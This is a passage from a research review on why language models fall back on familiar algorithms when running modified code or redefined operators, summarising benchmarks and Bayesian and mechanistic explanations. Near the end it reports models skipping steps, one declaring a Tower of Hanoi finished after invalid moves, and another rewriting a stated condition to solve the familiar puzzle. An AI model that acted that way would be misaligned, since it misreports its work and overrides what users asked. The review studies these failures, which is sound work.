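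This can't be the full explanation, because o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63%) than with the K rules (41%). In a separate test, models saw one statement and the variables' current values, and had to list the small-step rules needed to run it. QwQ still got 44% of these lists right with swapped operators, compared with 49% with ordinary ones. Finding the rule for + may only require matching the symbol, while calculating the final value also requires applying the rule.

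### Longer programs and full traces

Gemini's near-perfect scores did not hold up on longer programs. The benchmark has two further sets of 165 programs each. A language model translated one set from contest solutions, and a program generator produced the other at random. These are the results with K rules, again for ordinary rules, swapped operators and new symbols:

| Model | Translated programs | Generated programs |
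| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 83 / 31 / 61 | 16 / 0 / 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96 / 76 / 86 | 51 / 14 / 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 / 85 / 91 | 69 / 26 / 49 |

The two sets of programs run for about the same number of steps, with medians of 180 and 190. But the median generated program has 794 lines, compared with 106 for the translated ones, and its statements are denser. A single line may combine six terms, and loop and branch conditions are just as convoluted, so one step can involve many redefined operators. The swap lowered Gemini's score by 9 points on the translated programs and 43 on the generated ones.

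The scoring makes these failures look more complete than they were. With swapped operators, Gemini got every variable right in 26% of the generated programs, but it got an average of 53% of the variables right per program.

The hardest task was to write out the full trace, with every rule in order and the values of all variables after each one. Only four models managed this, even on the short programs. Gemini scored highest, using small-step rules. It reached 35% both with swapped operators and with new symbols, and 32% with ordinary rules, so the difficulty did not come from redefinition. A trace fails if it leaves out a single rule, even one that only looks up a variable. Gemini nearly always got the final values right on the same programs.

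GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, are the newest models in this experiment. Later models may well do better on the long programs, where even these two had a lot of room to improve.

### Do the wrong answers match the ordinary meanings?

Thimmaiah and colleagues report how often models were wrong on PLSemanticsBench, but not how many of the wrong answers match what the program would produce if its operators had their ordinary meanings. Yang and colleagues calculated this kind of reversion rate for mutated programs. It would be easy to add to PLSemanticsBench, since an interpreter can run each program a second time with the ordinary rules.

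The effect of step-by-step reasoning is some indirect evidence that models keep using the ordinary meanings of swapped operators. Four models took the test both ways, first giving only the answer and then reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised their accuracy by 43 to 52 points with ordinary K rules. It also helped a lot with new symbols, where Llama went from 12% to 56%. With swapped operators, Llama went from 4% to 3%, and accuracy fell slightly in seven of eight comparisons across the four models and two rule formats. This is what one would expect if the models worked through the program carefully but with the ordinary meanings, because better arithmetic would then lead them to the wrong answer more reliably.

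An appendix to the paper also gives the share of variables that models got right. With swapped operators and K rules, Llama got 3% of the programs right but 33% of the variables. A variable that the program sets to 5 ends up as 5 whatever + means, so a model that reverted completely to the usual meanings would still get some variables right. A model that made a random slip elsewhere in the program would too, so the 33% figure is consistent with either explanation.

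A model may also revert only part of the time. Suppose it follows the new rules for eight passes of a loop and then adds once where it should have subtracted. The final value will probably match neither the correct answer nor the ordinary one. Comparing final answers would count this as an execution error, even though the model used the familiar meaning of +. A reversion rate based on final answers could therefore be too low for redefined symbols.

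### Judging only whether a program runs

Calculating final values takes many steps, and a model can fail at any of them. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with a much shorter answer. The model gets the rules and a program, and has to decide whether the program runs to the end or stops with an error and, if there is an error, name the rule that the program breaks.

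Each of 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench has five faulty copies. One copy divides by zero, and another uses the remainder operator (%) with zero as the divisor. Two copies have a "break" or a "continue" outside any loop, where these keywords have no meaning. The last uses an undeclared variable.

All the models were openly available and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results with K rules, for ordinary rules, swapped operators and new symbols. Random guessing scores about 17%.

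| Model | Human-written programs | Generated programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | 99 / 77 / 98 | 89 / 58 / 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with written working | 99 / 79 / 91 | 88 / 54 / 66 |
| Ministral 3 14B, answer only | 90 / 75 / 32 | 65 / 37 / 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with written working | 99 / 81 / 72 | 73 / 48 / 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, answer only | 70 / 57 / 39 | 51 / 26 / 28 |

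Models scored far higher with swapped operators here than in the earlier experiment, but they may not have handled the swap any better, because a model can score nearly as well on this task while ignoring the swap completely. DeepSeek-Qwen-32B judged 77% of the human-written programs correctly, although it had calculated the final values for only 21% of them in the earlier experiment.

One of the faulty programs shows why. It is meant to find the whole-number square root of n, but it sets n to 0 inside the loop and then divides by it. Marinov and colleagues exchanged the operators in the program as well as in the rules, so that each program still does its original job. The loop then looks like this, with i starting at 1 and n at 10:

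```
while ((i / i) >= n) {
    n = 0;
    i = ((i * n) - 1);
    ans = (ans - 1);
};
```

In the prompt, / means multiply, * means divide, and >= means "at most". Under these rules, the loop starts because 1 times 1 is at most 10. The loop sets n to 0, and i * n then causes a division-by-zero error. With the ordinary meanings, the program skips the loop and ends normally because 1 divided by 1 is not at least 10. A model that reverts to those meanings will therefore answer that the program runs without error.

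Of the five kinds of error, only division by zero involves an operator that the swap changes. Programs with this error make up a sixth of the test. A model that read every operator in its ordinary sense would miss most of them but could still get nearly everything else right, scoring up to about 83%. It would lose a few more points where a reversed condition hides another error or creates a new one. The three best models scored 77%, 79% and 81%, about what one would expect from models that ignored the swap.

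The kinds of mistakes the models made also fit this explanation. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell when operators were swapped. DeepSeek-Qwen-32B made about 670 errors on human-written programs across both rule formats, and in 549 of them it said that a faulty program would run. About 505 of the 670 errors came from tests with swapped operators. Even if all the other kinds of error came from those tests, at least three quarters of the errors on them were cases where the model said a faulty program would run. Since the model was right 98% to 99% of the time with ordinary operators, random slips can't account for many of these errors.

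On average, new symbols caused larger losses than swapped operators, the reverse of what PLSemanticsBench found. Across all models on the human-written programs, the median loss was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped operators. The choice of errors probably explains much of this difference. New symbols replace "break", "continue", / and %, so they affect four of the five kinds of error, while the swap affects one. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning also lost the most with new symbols. Ministral 3 14B fell from 90% to 32% when it gave only the answer, but from 99% to 91% when it wrote out its reasoning.

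Some errors are unrelated to what the symbols mean. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen-32B correctly noticed that a five-line program took the remainder of a division by zero, but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23. This counted as a wrong answer, just as missing the division by zero would have.

### Redefined symbols compared with single edits

o3-mini made almost no mistakes on Yang and colleagues' mutated list functions, but it got 41% of the short programs right with swapped operators and K rules. QwQ also did well on the mutated functions, but its score fell to 7% with swapped operators and small-step rules. Both models were almost perfect on the same short programs with ordinary rules, so neither the programs themselves nor the requirement to get every variable right can explain the difference.

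The number of changes alone can't explain why o3-mini's score fell to 41% with the swap. The swap alters the meaning of twelve operators, while a mutated program contains a single edit. But the new symbols replace about twenty signs, and o3-mini still scored 84% with them.

Another factor is how often the model has to apply a change. Even a short loop compares and adds on every pass, and the model could revert to the usual meaning at each operation. Small error rates compound, as they do in other long procedures. At 95.6% accuracy per redefined operator, with independent errors, a model gets 20 in a row right about 41% of the time. So o3-mini might have followed the new rules almost every time and still failed on most programs. Repetition would also help explain the much larger losses on the dense generated programs. But some of the difficulty remains without repetition. When o3-mini had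 to list the K rules for running a single statement, its accuracy fell from 93% with ordinary operators to 65% with swapped ones.

The third candidate is conflict with habit, and the gap between swapped operators and new symbols is the best evidence for it. A mutated program also goes against habit, but in a different way. In the mutated slice function, for example, the new > sign kept its ordinary meaning. A model could go wrong by assuming the function was the familiar version, but reading the line as ordinary code would give the right answer. With swapped operators, the usual reading gives the wrong answer. Reasoning models like o3-mini have learned to go through a program line by line, which keeps them from mistaking it for a more familiar program but not from reading + as addition.

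Researchers could separate these explanations by redefining a single operator. They could compare programs that use it once with programs that use it in every pass of a loop, then repeat both tests with an unfamiliar sign. If o3-mini failed when a redefined + appeared only once, conflict with the usual meaning would be enough to cause the error. The main problem would be applying the new meaning repeatedly if the model failed only in the loops.

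## Why models fall back on the familiar version

Someone who receives the Padovan loop from a colleague might conclude that the colleague wants Padovan numbers, or that the colleague meant to write the Fibonacci loop and typed one wrong letter. The Fibonacci sequence is far better known, which makes a typo more plausible, but most people who write its loop get it right. The simplest account of reversion is that a language model's answers reflect the same balance between how well known the sequence is and how rare typos are.

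### Weighing the possible procedures

As a formula, the account looks like this:

```
p(y | prompt, x) = sum over A of  p(A | prompt) * p(y | A, x)
```

Here x is the input, y is a possible answer, and A stands for each procedure that the prompt might mean. The weight p(A | prompt) is the probability that the prompt means A, and p(y | A, x) is the probability of the answer y if the model carries out A on x.

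The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence. Each weight is proportional to the procedure's prior probability times the probability that someone who wanted that procedure would write this text.

Suppose people want the Fibonacci loop 99 times as often as the Padovan loop. Someone who wants Fibonacci numbers has a 0.001 chance of writing one particular version of the Padovan loop by mistake. Someone who wants Padovan numbers has a 0.5 chance of writing that version, since there are other ways to write the same loop.

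| | Fibonacci | Padovan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior odds | 99 | 1 |
| Chance of writing this text | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.099 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 16.5% | 83.5% |

The Fibonacci loop keeps a weight of 0.099 / 0.599, or about 16.5%. If something else in the prompt, such as a remark that the loop is deliberately unusual, reduces the probability of a mistake by a factor of 100, the product falls from 0.099 to 0.00099 and the weight falls to about 0.2%.

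These inputs are invented, so it is a coincidence that 16.5% is close to GPT-4o's reversion rate on common list functions. With these chances of writing the text, the Fibonacci loop would outweigh the Padovan loop only if people wanted Fibonacci more than 500 times as often. If the chance of a mistake were 0.01, as it might be for typing > instead of >=, the textbook version's share would rise to 66%. Reversion should therefore be most common when the variant is a very small edit of the textbook version, and less common when it differs in several places.

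Execution errors affect the other term. A model that runs the Padovan loop correctly 92% of the time, and always gets the Fibonacci number right, would answer 12 in about 77% of runs and 55 in 16.5%. In the remaining 7% or so, it would give another number, such as 11.

These percentages assume that the software draws answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Many systems favour the most probable answer, and some always pick it. A system that always picks it would give 12 on every run here, but would give 55 on every run if another prompt left the Fibonacci loop with a weight of 51%. The same model could therefore look perfectly reliable on one variant and be wrong every time on another.

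The steps a model writes out also shift the weights, because its later predictions depend on them. On the pass where i = 4, the Padovan loop gives 2 and the Fibonacci loop gives 3. Suppose a model gets this sum wrong 1% of the time in either loop. Writing 2 then lowers the weight of the Fibonacci loop from 16.5% to about 0.2%, while writing 3 raises it to about 95%. According to the formula, then, a model that writes out its steps commits to one of the loops as soon as they differ.

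### Where the formula comes from

The idea is older than the research on variants. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They wrote the output's probability as a weighted sum over "concepts", hidden properties of a document such as being a list of people and their nationalities. The prompt determines each concept's weight.

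They then considered idealised training data, in which a simple statistical process generates each document from one concept. They proved that a model that has learned such data perfectly will settle on the right concept as the prompt gains examples, if the concepts differ enough from each other. Experiments on a small artificial dataset agreed with the theory.

The proof assumes that the right concept is one of those behind the training data, but a newly invented variant is not. The familiar algorithm may therefore compete with a general habit of doing what each line of code specifies, rather than with a stored copy of the variant. The formula also covers this case, since A can stand for the habit.

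*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from such toy settings to large models. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Xiong, Cai and colleagues give almost the same formula as the one above, with tasks in place of procedures, but call it an over-simplification of how a language model works.

Their experiments show that a model's probabilities can be split between tasks. One kind of prompt contained 80 additions in random order, 20 each answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, followed by a new sum such as 91 + 83. Llama-3 70B, Qwen-1.5 72B and GPT-3.5 each gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two of the tasks. Since all four tasks had the same number of examples, a perfectly calibrated model would have given each a quarter of the probability. Llama instead favoured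 digits and Qwen favoured English words, preferences that the prompt did not justify.

Older models also seem to give too much weight to familiar code. Yang and colleagues instructed models to run each program exactly as written, so it doesn't matter whether the programmer made a mistake, and an ideal reader would give the textbook version almost no weight. DeepSeek-Coder-7B still reverted to the textbook version on more than half of the mutated list functions.

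The formula describes behaviour, and nobody has shown that models calculate it internally. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar Bayesian argument but explicitly does not claim that models compute a prior and a likelihood. It argues that next-word prediction has this structure, so a system that is good at it will often behave as if it did the calculation.

Models presumably fall back on familiar algorithms because these appear so often in the training data. They can learn the logic of a piece of code as well as its wording. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) had four open models complete functions from their training data, giving them little more than each function's first line and the code before it. A coding agent then ran the original function and the completion on the same inputs.

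Depending on the model and dataset, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the completions behaved like the original but had different text, while an earlier version of the model that had not yet trained on that code failed to reproduce the behaviour. This was more common for functions whose logic recurred in the training data in different forms. Most of the functions were obscure, chosen because they contained specific logic such as business rules, and the task was to write code, not run it. But if models can retain the logic of obscure functions, they should also retain the logic of bubble sort, which would help explain why accuracy still fell on variants when function names were removed.

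### Probabilities and preferences

Testing this explanation on the Padovan loop requires looking at a model's token probabilities, because the final answer doesn't show the alternatives. La Malfa and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a model that continues a given text. They gave it templates of the Fibonacci and Padovan functions to complete and recorded the most likely next tokens. These tokens all suited the function on the Fibonacci template, but on the Padovan template the third most likely token continued the code as a Fibonacci function.

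The formula predicts this result when the textbook version isn't the model's top choice but keeps some weight. A user who saw only the top choice wouldn't see that weight. But the finding comes from one pair of functions and one old model, and it concerns code completion, so it doesn't show how likely the same model would be to answer 55 after running the whole loop.

Yang and colleagues tested preferences on a much larger scale. They showed each model an original program, its mutated version and an input, then asked it to choose the program it was more confident in reasoning about and predict that program's output. The prompt did not mention that one program was an edited copy of the other. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, in case a model favoured whichever program came first.

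The ten models chose the original 79.0% to 98.9% of the time on the common list functions, but 46.6% to 55.8% of the time, close to chance, on the randomly generated programs. The two versions of every program differ by a single edit, so they take roughly equal effort to run. The models' preference therefore depended on whether the program was familiar rather than on the effort it required.

Part of the preference may come from the function names, which fit only the original versions.

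The reasoning models had the same preference even though they rarely or never reverted. o3-mini chose the original list function 97.4% of the time but never reverted to it when it had to run the mutated one. In terms of the formula, the familiar version may still have had a high prior in these models, but one that the text of the program outweighed. If so, training models to reason made them better at following the code where it differs from the familiar version, without removing their preference for that version.

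### The counterfactual tasks of 2023

Two studies from 2023 found that models do worse on unusual versions of tasks they otherwise do well. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one of the usual assumptions in each of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and drawing. For example, they had models add numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62, but in base 9 it is 63, because you carry at nine instead of ten. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

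Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 or 16 is, but people use it far less. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, so how common a base was mattered more than how close it was to base 10. Worked examples narrowed the gap, and with 16 in the prompt, accuracy reached 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Under the formula, the examples would add weight to the unusual rule. But they also show how to carry in that base, so they may simply have made GPT-4 better at the sums.

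Wu and colleagues also made up a programming language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what programs output fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in the new language. To check that GPT-4 had understood the change, the researchers gave it much simpler programs, such as ones that look up a single element, and it got 90.9% of them right. Small lapses could still account for much of the drop, because a longer program may look up many elements. A model that gets each look-up right 90.9% of the time, independently, gets 11 in a row right only 35% of the time. The lapses could be reversions to counting from 0 or slips of some other kind, so the results don't prove that GPT-4 knew the rule and reverted anyway.

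McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of tasks that are equally hard in principle. Their clearest case is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious classroom example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with each of the other shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2.

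How common a task is clearly affects how well a model does it, but most failures are not reversions to the familiar version. In one example, GPT-4 had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which gives 490.2. The familiar version, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, which would give 622.4. GPT-4 answered 457.6, which matches neither. In another example, it had to join the second letters of seven words, which gives PARTIES. The more common task, joining the first letters, would give AMPSFMA. GPT-4 wrote PLEEGET. Both mistakes suggest that GPT-4 had little training on the rare task, not that it carried out the common one instead.

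Another effect in the same study is closer to reversion. Even with the common shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. With a shift of 12, a message that should have decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" produced the fluent but almost entirely wrong "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

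McCoy and colleagues argue that a model that is uncertain which output fits the input will tend to produce outputs that are common in general. By this argument, a model might also answer 55 because that number is frequent in text about such loops, without following the Fibonacci procedure at all.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1-preview did about equally well on both versions, but it did worse on the rare versions when the tasks were harder. For example, it was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when all the words began with "i" and it had to compare later letters.

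The length of o1-preview's hidden reasoning also differed. The model got 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms right, but generated far more tokens for the second-letter ones. The rare version still took more work, even though it no longer lowered accuracy much. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so these results don't show how large the differences are in 2026 models.

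### Following a changed rule through a model

Unlike these experiments, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) looks inside a model, using off-by-one addition as a small example of a familiar rule competing with an unusual one. The prompt gives examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the model has to complete 3+3=. A model that has picked up the pattern answers 7, and one that sticks to ordinary addition answers 6. All six models tested could learn the pattern, and they did better with more examples.

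To find out which parts of a model are responsible, Ye and colleagues used a method called path patching. They concentrated on attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and record what every head produces.
2. Run it on the off-by-one sums.
3. During the off-by-one run, replace one head's output with its recorded output from the ordinary run.
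4. See whether the model's prediction moves from 7 back towards 6.

In Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, three groups of attention heads work in sequence. The first group seems to detect, at each example's answer, that the number differs from the expected one. The second carries this difference to the new sum, and the third combines the results into the final prediction. Each head in the second group supplies part of the adjustment. For instance, one raises the probability of the next number up, while another lowers the probability of the ordinary answer.

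Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six heads in the middle group at once. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. After learning the new rule, the model apparently still worked out the ordinary sum first, then corrected it in its later layers, so removing the correction left the ordinary sum. Three other models contained similar groups of heads.

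The same heads also contribute to addition in base 8, a more realistic variant. To turn a base-10 sum into a base-8 one, a model has to change neither digit, only the last one, or both, depending on the carry. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts of each kind, with 32 worked examples in every prompt:

| Example | Base-10 sum | Base-8 sum | Left as the base-10 sum | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
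| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93% | 93% |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 83% | 14% |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 68% | 16% |

The last two rows contain distinguishing inputs, so the column for unchanged sums is effectively a reversion rate. Most of the errors in those rows were exactly the base-10 answer. The model could apply a constant correction but usually failed when the correction depended on the digits. A modified algorithm is more like the digit-dependent case, because an edited comparison or a changed branch affects only some inputs.

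The weighted-sum formula suggests that a model weighs complete alternatives, whereas Gemma seems to produce the familiar answer and then revise it. Either process would give the familiar answer when the evidence for the unusual rule has too little effect, so we can't tell from the final outputs which is right. The process may also differ between tasks. Xiong and colleagues could reproduce their mixed predictions by blending the internal vectors that represent individual tasks, which is closer to a weighted sum.

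The off-by-one experiment has clear limits as a model of reversion. Gemma learned the rule from examples rather than written instructions, answered without intermediate steps, and only had to shift a result up or down. Gemma may use different internal mechanisms to follow a rule written as pseudocode.

### Losing track as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for wrong answers on variants is that models are bad at keeping track of variables, and they do make such mistakes. La Malfa and colleagues examined GPT-4o's errors on tasks with no textbook version, such as a series of trades between several people or the equivalent lines of code. GPT-4o took goods from one person without giving them to the other, merged consecutive trades, and kept using a variable's old value after the program had set it to zero.

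Under this explanation, a variant is harder only because the model has had less practice with it. That would account for lower accuracy on base-9 sums, rare ciphers, and La Malfa and colleagues' five variants. These results are therefore consistent with both explanations, although people often cite them as evidence of recitation.

The two explanations predict different wrong answers. A model that loses track of variables should make scattered errors that match the textbook output only by chance, but on the mutated list functions, models gave the textbook output far too often for that. On the base-8 sums, the unadjusted base-10 answer was also far more common than the other errors. Losing track also doesn't explain why models favored the original list functions but showed no preference between two random programs.

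A combination of the two explanations is harder to rule out. A model may start running the variant, lose its place, and only then fall back on the familiar answer. Familiarity would then determine which wrong answer it gives but would not cause additional errors, so models should make no more errors on mutated list functions than on mutated random programs of similar difficulty.

The stronger non-reasoning models were wrong much more often on the mutated list functions than on the mutated random programs. GPT-4o got 19.9% of the list functions and 6.5% of the random programs wrong, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 26.6% and 12.8% wrong. The two sets of programs are not matched for difficulty, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that resembling a known function made the mutated list functions harder to run correctly.

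DeepSeek-Coder-7B had the opposite result. It got 68.4% of the mutated list functions wrong and 75.8% of the mutated random programs. A model this weak loses track of most programs anyway, so the combined explanation may well be right for it. That explanation could also partly account for why older models reverted more on longer functions, where they had more chances to lose their place and then fall back on the familiar result.

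## Skipped steps, assumed mistakes and what the written working shows

Some models start running the variant but lose their place halfway through. Others skip the steps and give the expected result, or read the changed line correctly but treat it as a mistake in the prompt.

### Sorting without running the sort

In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues found that models skipped steps when simulating sorting algorithms. They tested eight algorithms, each with an iterative version, which uses loops, and a recursive version, which calls itself on part of the list. The lists held 10, 20, 30 or 40 random whole numbers between 0 and 100. Bubble sort makes 45 comparisons on 10 numbers and 780 on 40, so a model that simulated every comparison should have written much more and made more mistakes on the longer lists.

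On the longest lists, which had 40 numbers, GPT-3.5-Turbo stopped simulating the code and simply output the numbers in order. La Malfa and colleagues call this a "lazy execution regime". These replies were accurate, but considerably shorter than those for lists with fewer numbers. The model's accuracy depended only weakly on how many steps an algorithm takes, and it was higher for well-known sorts than for less common ones.

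The clear evidence for skipping comes from one old model, and it is less certain whether stronger models also skipped steps. In the main text of their 2025 version, La Malfa and colleagues write that the same trends affect GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. In the appendix, however, they report that GPT-4 kept simulating on long lists and that Llama-3-70B generally failed to recognise that the task was sorting.

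This kind of skipping causes errors only when the code doesn't fully sort the list, so it otherwise goes unnoticed. For example, a bubble sort that stops after two passes turns 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 into 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 and then into 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, which is the correct output. A model that skips these passes gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

On short lists, the variant and the textbook algorithm often give the same result. Each pass moves a number at most one place to the left, so two passes are enough to sort the list if no number has more than two larger ones in front of it. That is true of 18 of the 24 possible orders of four different numbers, but only about 0.4% of the orders of ten. A model that sorts four numbers without running the variant will therefore probably still give the right answer. On 40 numbers, where GPT-3.5-Turbo skipped the simulation, the variant almost never produces a sorted list.

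Sometimes the output shows that the model skipped the algorithm or ran it carelessly. In one example, the list had 30 numbers, including 58 four times. The model's reply was correctly ordered but had only 29 numbers, with 58 three times. A bubble sort only swaps neighbours, so it can't lose a number. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model dropped one 58 because four equal numbers in a row were too improbable as text.

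The comparison between well-known and less common sorts is weaker than it looks, because some of the programs are the same. In the appendix, the recursive "insertion sort" and "selection sort" have identical code, which finds the smallest remaining number and moves it to the front. The iterative "bubble sort" and "selection sort" are also identical, and both are bubble sorts. The iterative Timsort, a more elaborate algorithm, works in blocks of 32 numbers, so on lists of 10, 20 or 30 it only performs an insertion sort. Any difference in score between two identical programs would be due to chance or the prompt, not the algorithm. The short replies on long lists don't depend on these labels.

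A model can skip steps and still be right. If a program changes five variables and the question is about one of them, the model can ignore lines that can't affect that variable. La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B on programs of this kind and found that both could use this shortcut. GPT-4 also beat Llama-3-70B on deeply nested loops while writing less, apparently by recognising the pattern in the loop.

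Such shortcuts can go wrong too. In one program, GPT-4 had to find the final value of a variable, a4. It correctly noted that the last line to change a4 copies the value of a3, which was 20 at that point. But it then applied two changes made to a3 after that line and answered 22 instead of 20.

A model can safely take a shortcut if it follows from the code in the prompt. Giving the usual result of a familiar loop is safe only if the loop is the familiar one, which the model can't check without reading every line.

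### Misreading the changed line now and then

Other models do run the variant but occasionally misread the changed line as the usual one. If each use of the line has an independent 2% chance of being misread, a run that uses it 30 times has a 45% chance of at least one misreading (1 − 0.98^30).

As with redefined symbols, a single mistake rarely gives the textbook algorithm's answer. Suppose a model runs the Padovan loop for n = 10 but, at i = 6 only, misreads "set b to c" as the Fibonacci loop's "set b to d". Then b holds 4 instead of 3, and the loop ends at 14.

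To reach 55, the model would have to misread the line on all seven passes from i = 3 to i = 9. If each misreading were independent and had a probability of 0.02, this would happen about once in 780 billion runs. The misreadings are probably not independent, since a model reads its own earlier steps and may repeat a mistake. Even so, an answer of 55 suggests that the model followed or recalled the whole Fibonacci loop, whereas a passing lapse is the likelier explanation for 14.

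Mistakes also accumulate in procedures that resemble nothing familiar. Panda and colleagues measured the steep decline between 5 and 95 steps on random chains of arithmetic. Each chain starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and every later step combines two earlier results, as in S7 = S6 − S4. These chains have no textbook version, so none of the wrong answers can be reversions to one.

Some of the failures had little to do with arithmetic:

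- *Missing answers.* The share of replies with an answer in the requested format fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. This could account for up to about 57% of the drop in accuracy.
- *Under-executed traces.* Models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the share of traces with the right number of steps fell by 57 points.
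- *Premature answers.* Some models gave an answer before any working. In one case, Olmo-3-7B answered 42 when the correct result was 8. The prompt used 42 as its example of a correctly formatted answer, so the model may have copied it.

After a wrong first answer, models almost never gave the correct one later in the same reply. They also did worse when a step needed results from further back. Letting steps draw on any of the last seven results lowered average accuracy by 24 points.

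The figures probably overstate how badly these models follow steps. The prompt included instructions both to show every intermediate value and to output only the answer. Some multiplication chains ended in numbers as large as 10^190, and the models had to match the correct result to three decimal places. On average, the models scored 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The study also left out commercial frontier models, which may do much better.

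### The dispute over supplied algorithms

The Tower of Hanoi failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* also involved long procedures. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. Giving the models the algorithm did not help on this puzzle or on Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers must swap places along a row. The paper attributes this to a weakness in following logical steps, on the grounds that following an algorithm should take much less computation than devising one.

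These failures can't be reversions either, because the prompt gave the textbook algorithm. A model that ignored the prompt and recalled the usual solution would have made the right moves. The models probably knew the algorithm already, which may also be why including it didn't help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replies that the models understood the solution but declined to write it all out. In one replication of the experiment, a model stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continues and that it wanted "to avoid making this too long". A scoring program that requires every move counts this as a failure.

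Output limits can explain only part of the collapse. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so the complete list for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and fits within the 64,000-token limit, but the list for 13 disks doesn't. Yet most models collapsed before nine disks, and the list for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this early collapse and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write.

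Counting incomplete lists separately from lists with an illegal move would show how much of the collapse is due to stopping early. The original results suggest that stopping early does not explain all of it, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake within 50 moves with 12.

Lawsen also points out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. The original study scored models as failing these impossible cases. This is a serious flaw, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the two puzzles that came with an algorithm.

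Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and none needed more than 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. This shows that the models can write the algorithm, but running it is a different task, and a model could write a correct Fibonacci function and still get the Padovan loop wrong.

Both sides agree that models wrote less when the puzzles were very hard. In the original experiment, reasoning models used more tokens as the number of disks grew, then fewer as they approached the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes this as a sign that models implicitly recognise that they can't finish.

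The pattern resembles GPT-3.5-Turbo's short replies to long lists, but the result is different. A model can skip the steps of a sort and still write the sorted list, because the numbers are in the prompt and only their order has to change. In the Tower of Hanoi, the answer is the list of moves, so a model that skips the moves has no answer to submit.

The model can state only the final position without making the moves. A case study in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows a small model, Qwen3-4B, doing this on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. It made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one and more invalid moves after that. At move 63 it declared that all the disks were on the last peg. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 would be enough only for six.

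The Tower of Hanoi could test whether a model reverts to the textbook algorithm if the prompt changed one of the puzzle's rules. For example, the prompt could allow moves only between neighbouring pegs and supply an algorithm that works under this rule. Three disks would then take 26 moves instead of 7, and the usual solution would break the rule on its first move.

### Treating the variant as a mistake

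Skipping and lapses both involve reading too little of the procedure. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead studies models that read an unusual condition and then override it. The researchers changed a condition in well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer works.

One of their puzzles changes the story behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model changed "permanently" to "temporarily" in its working and then calculated Fibonacci numbers. In another case, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but the model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

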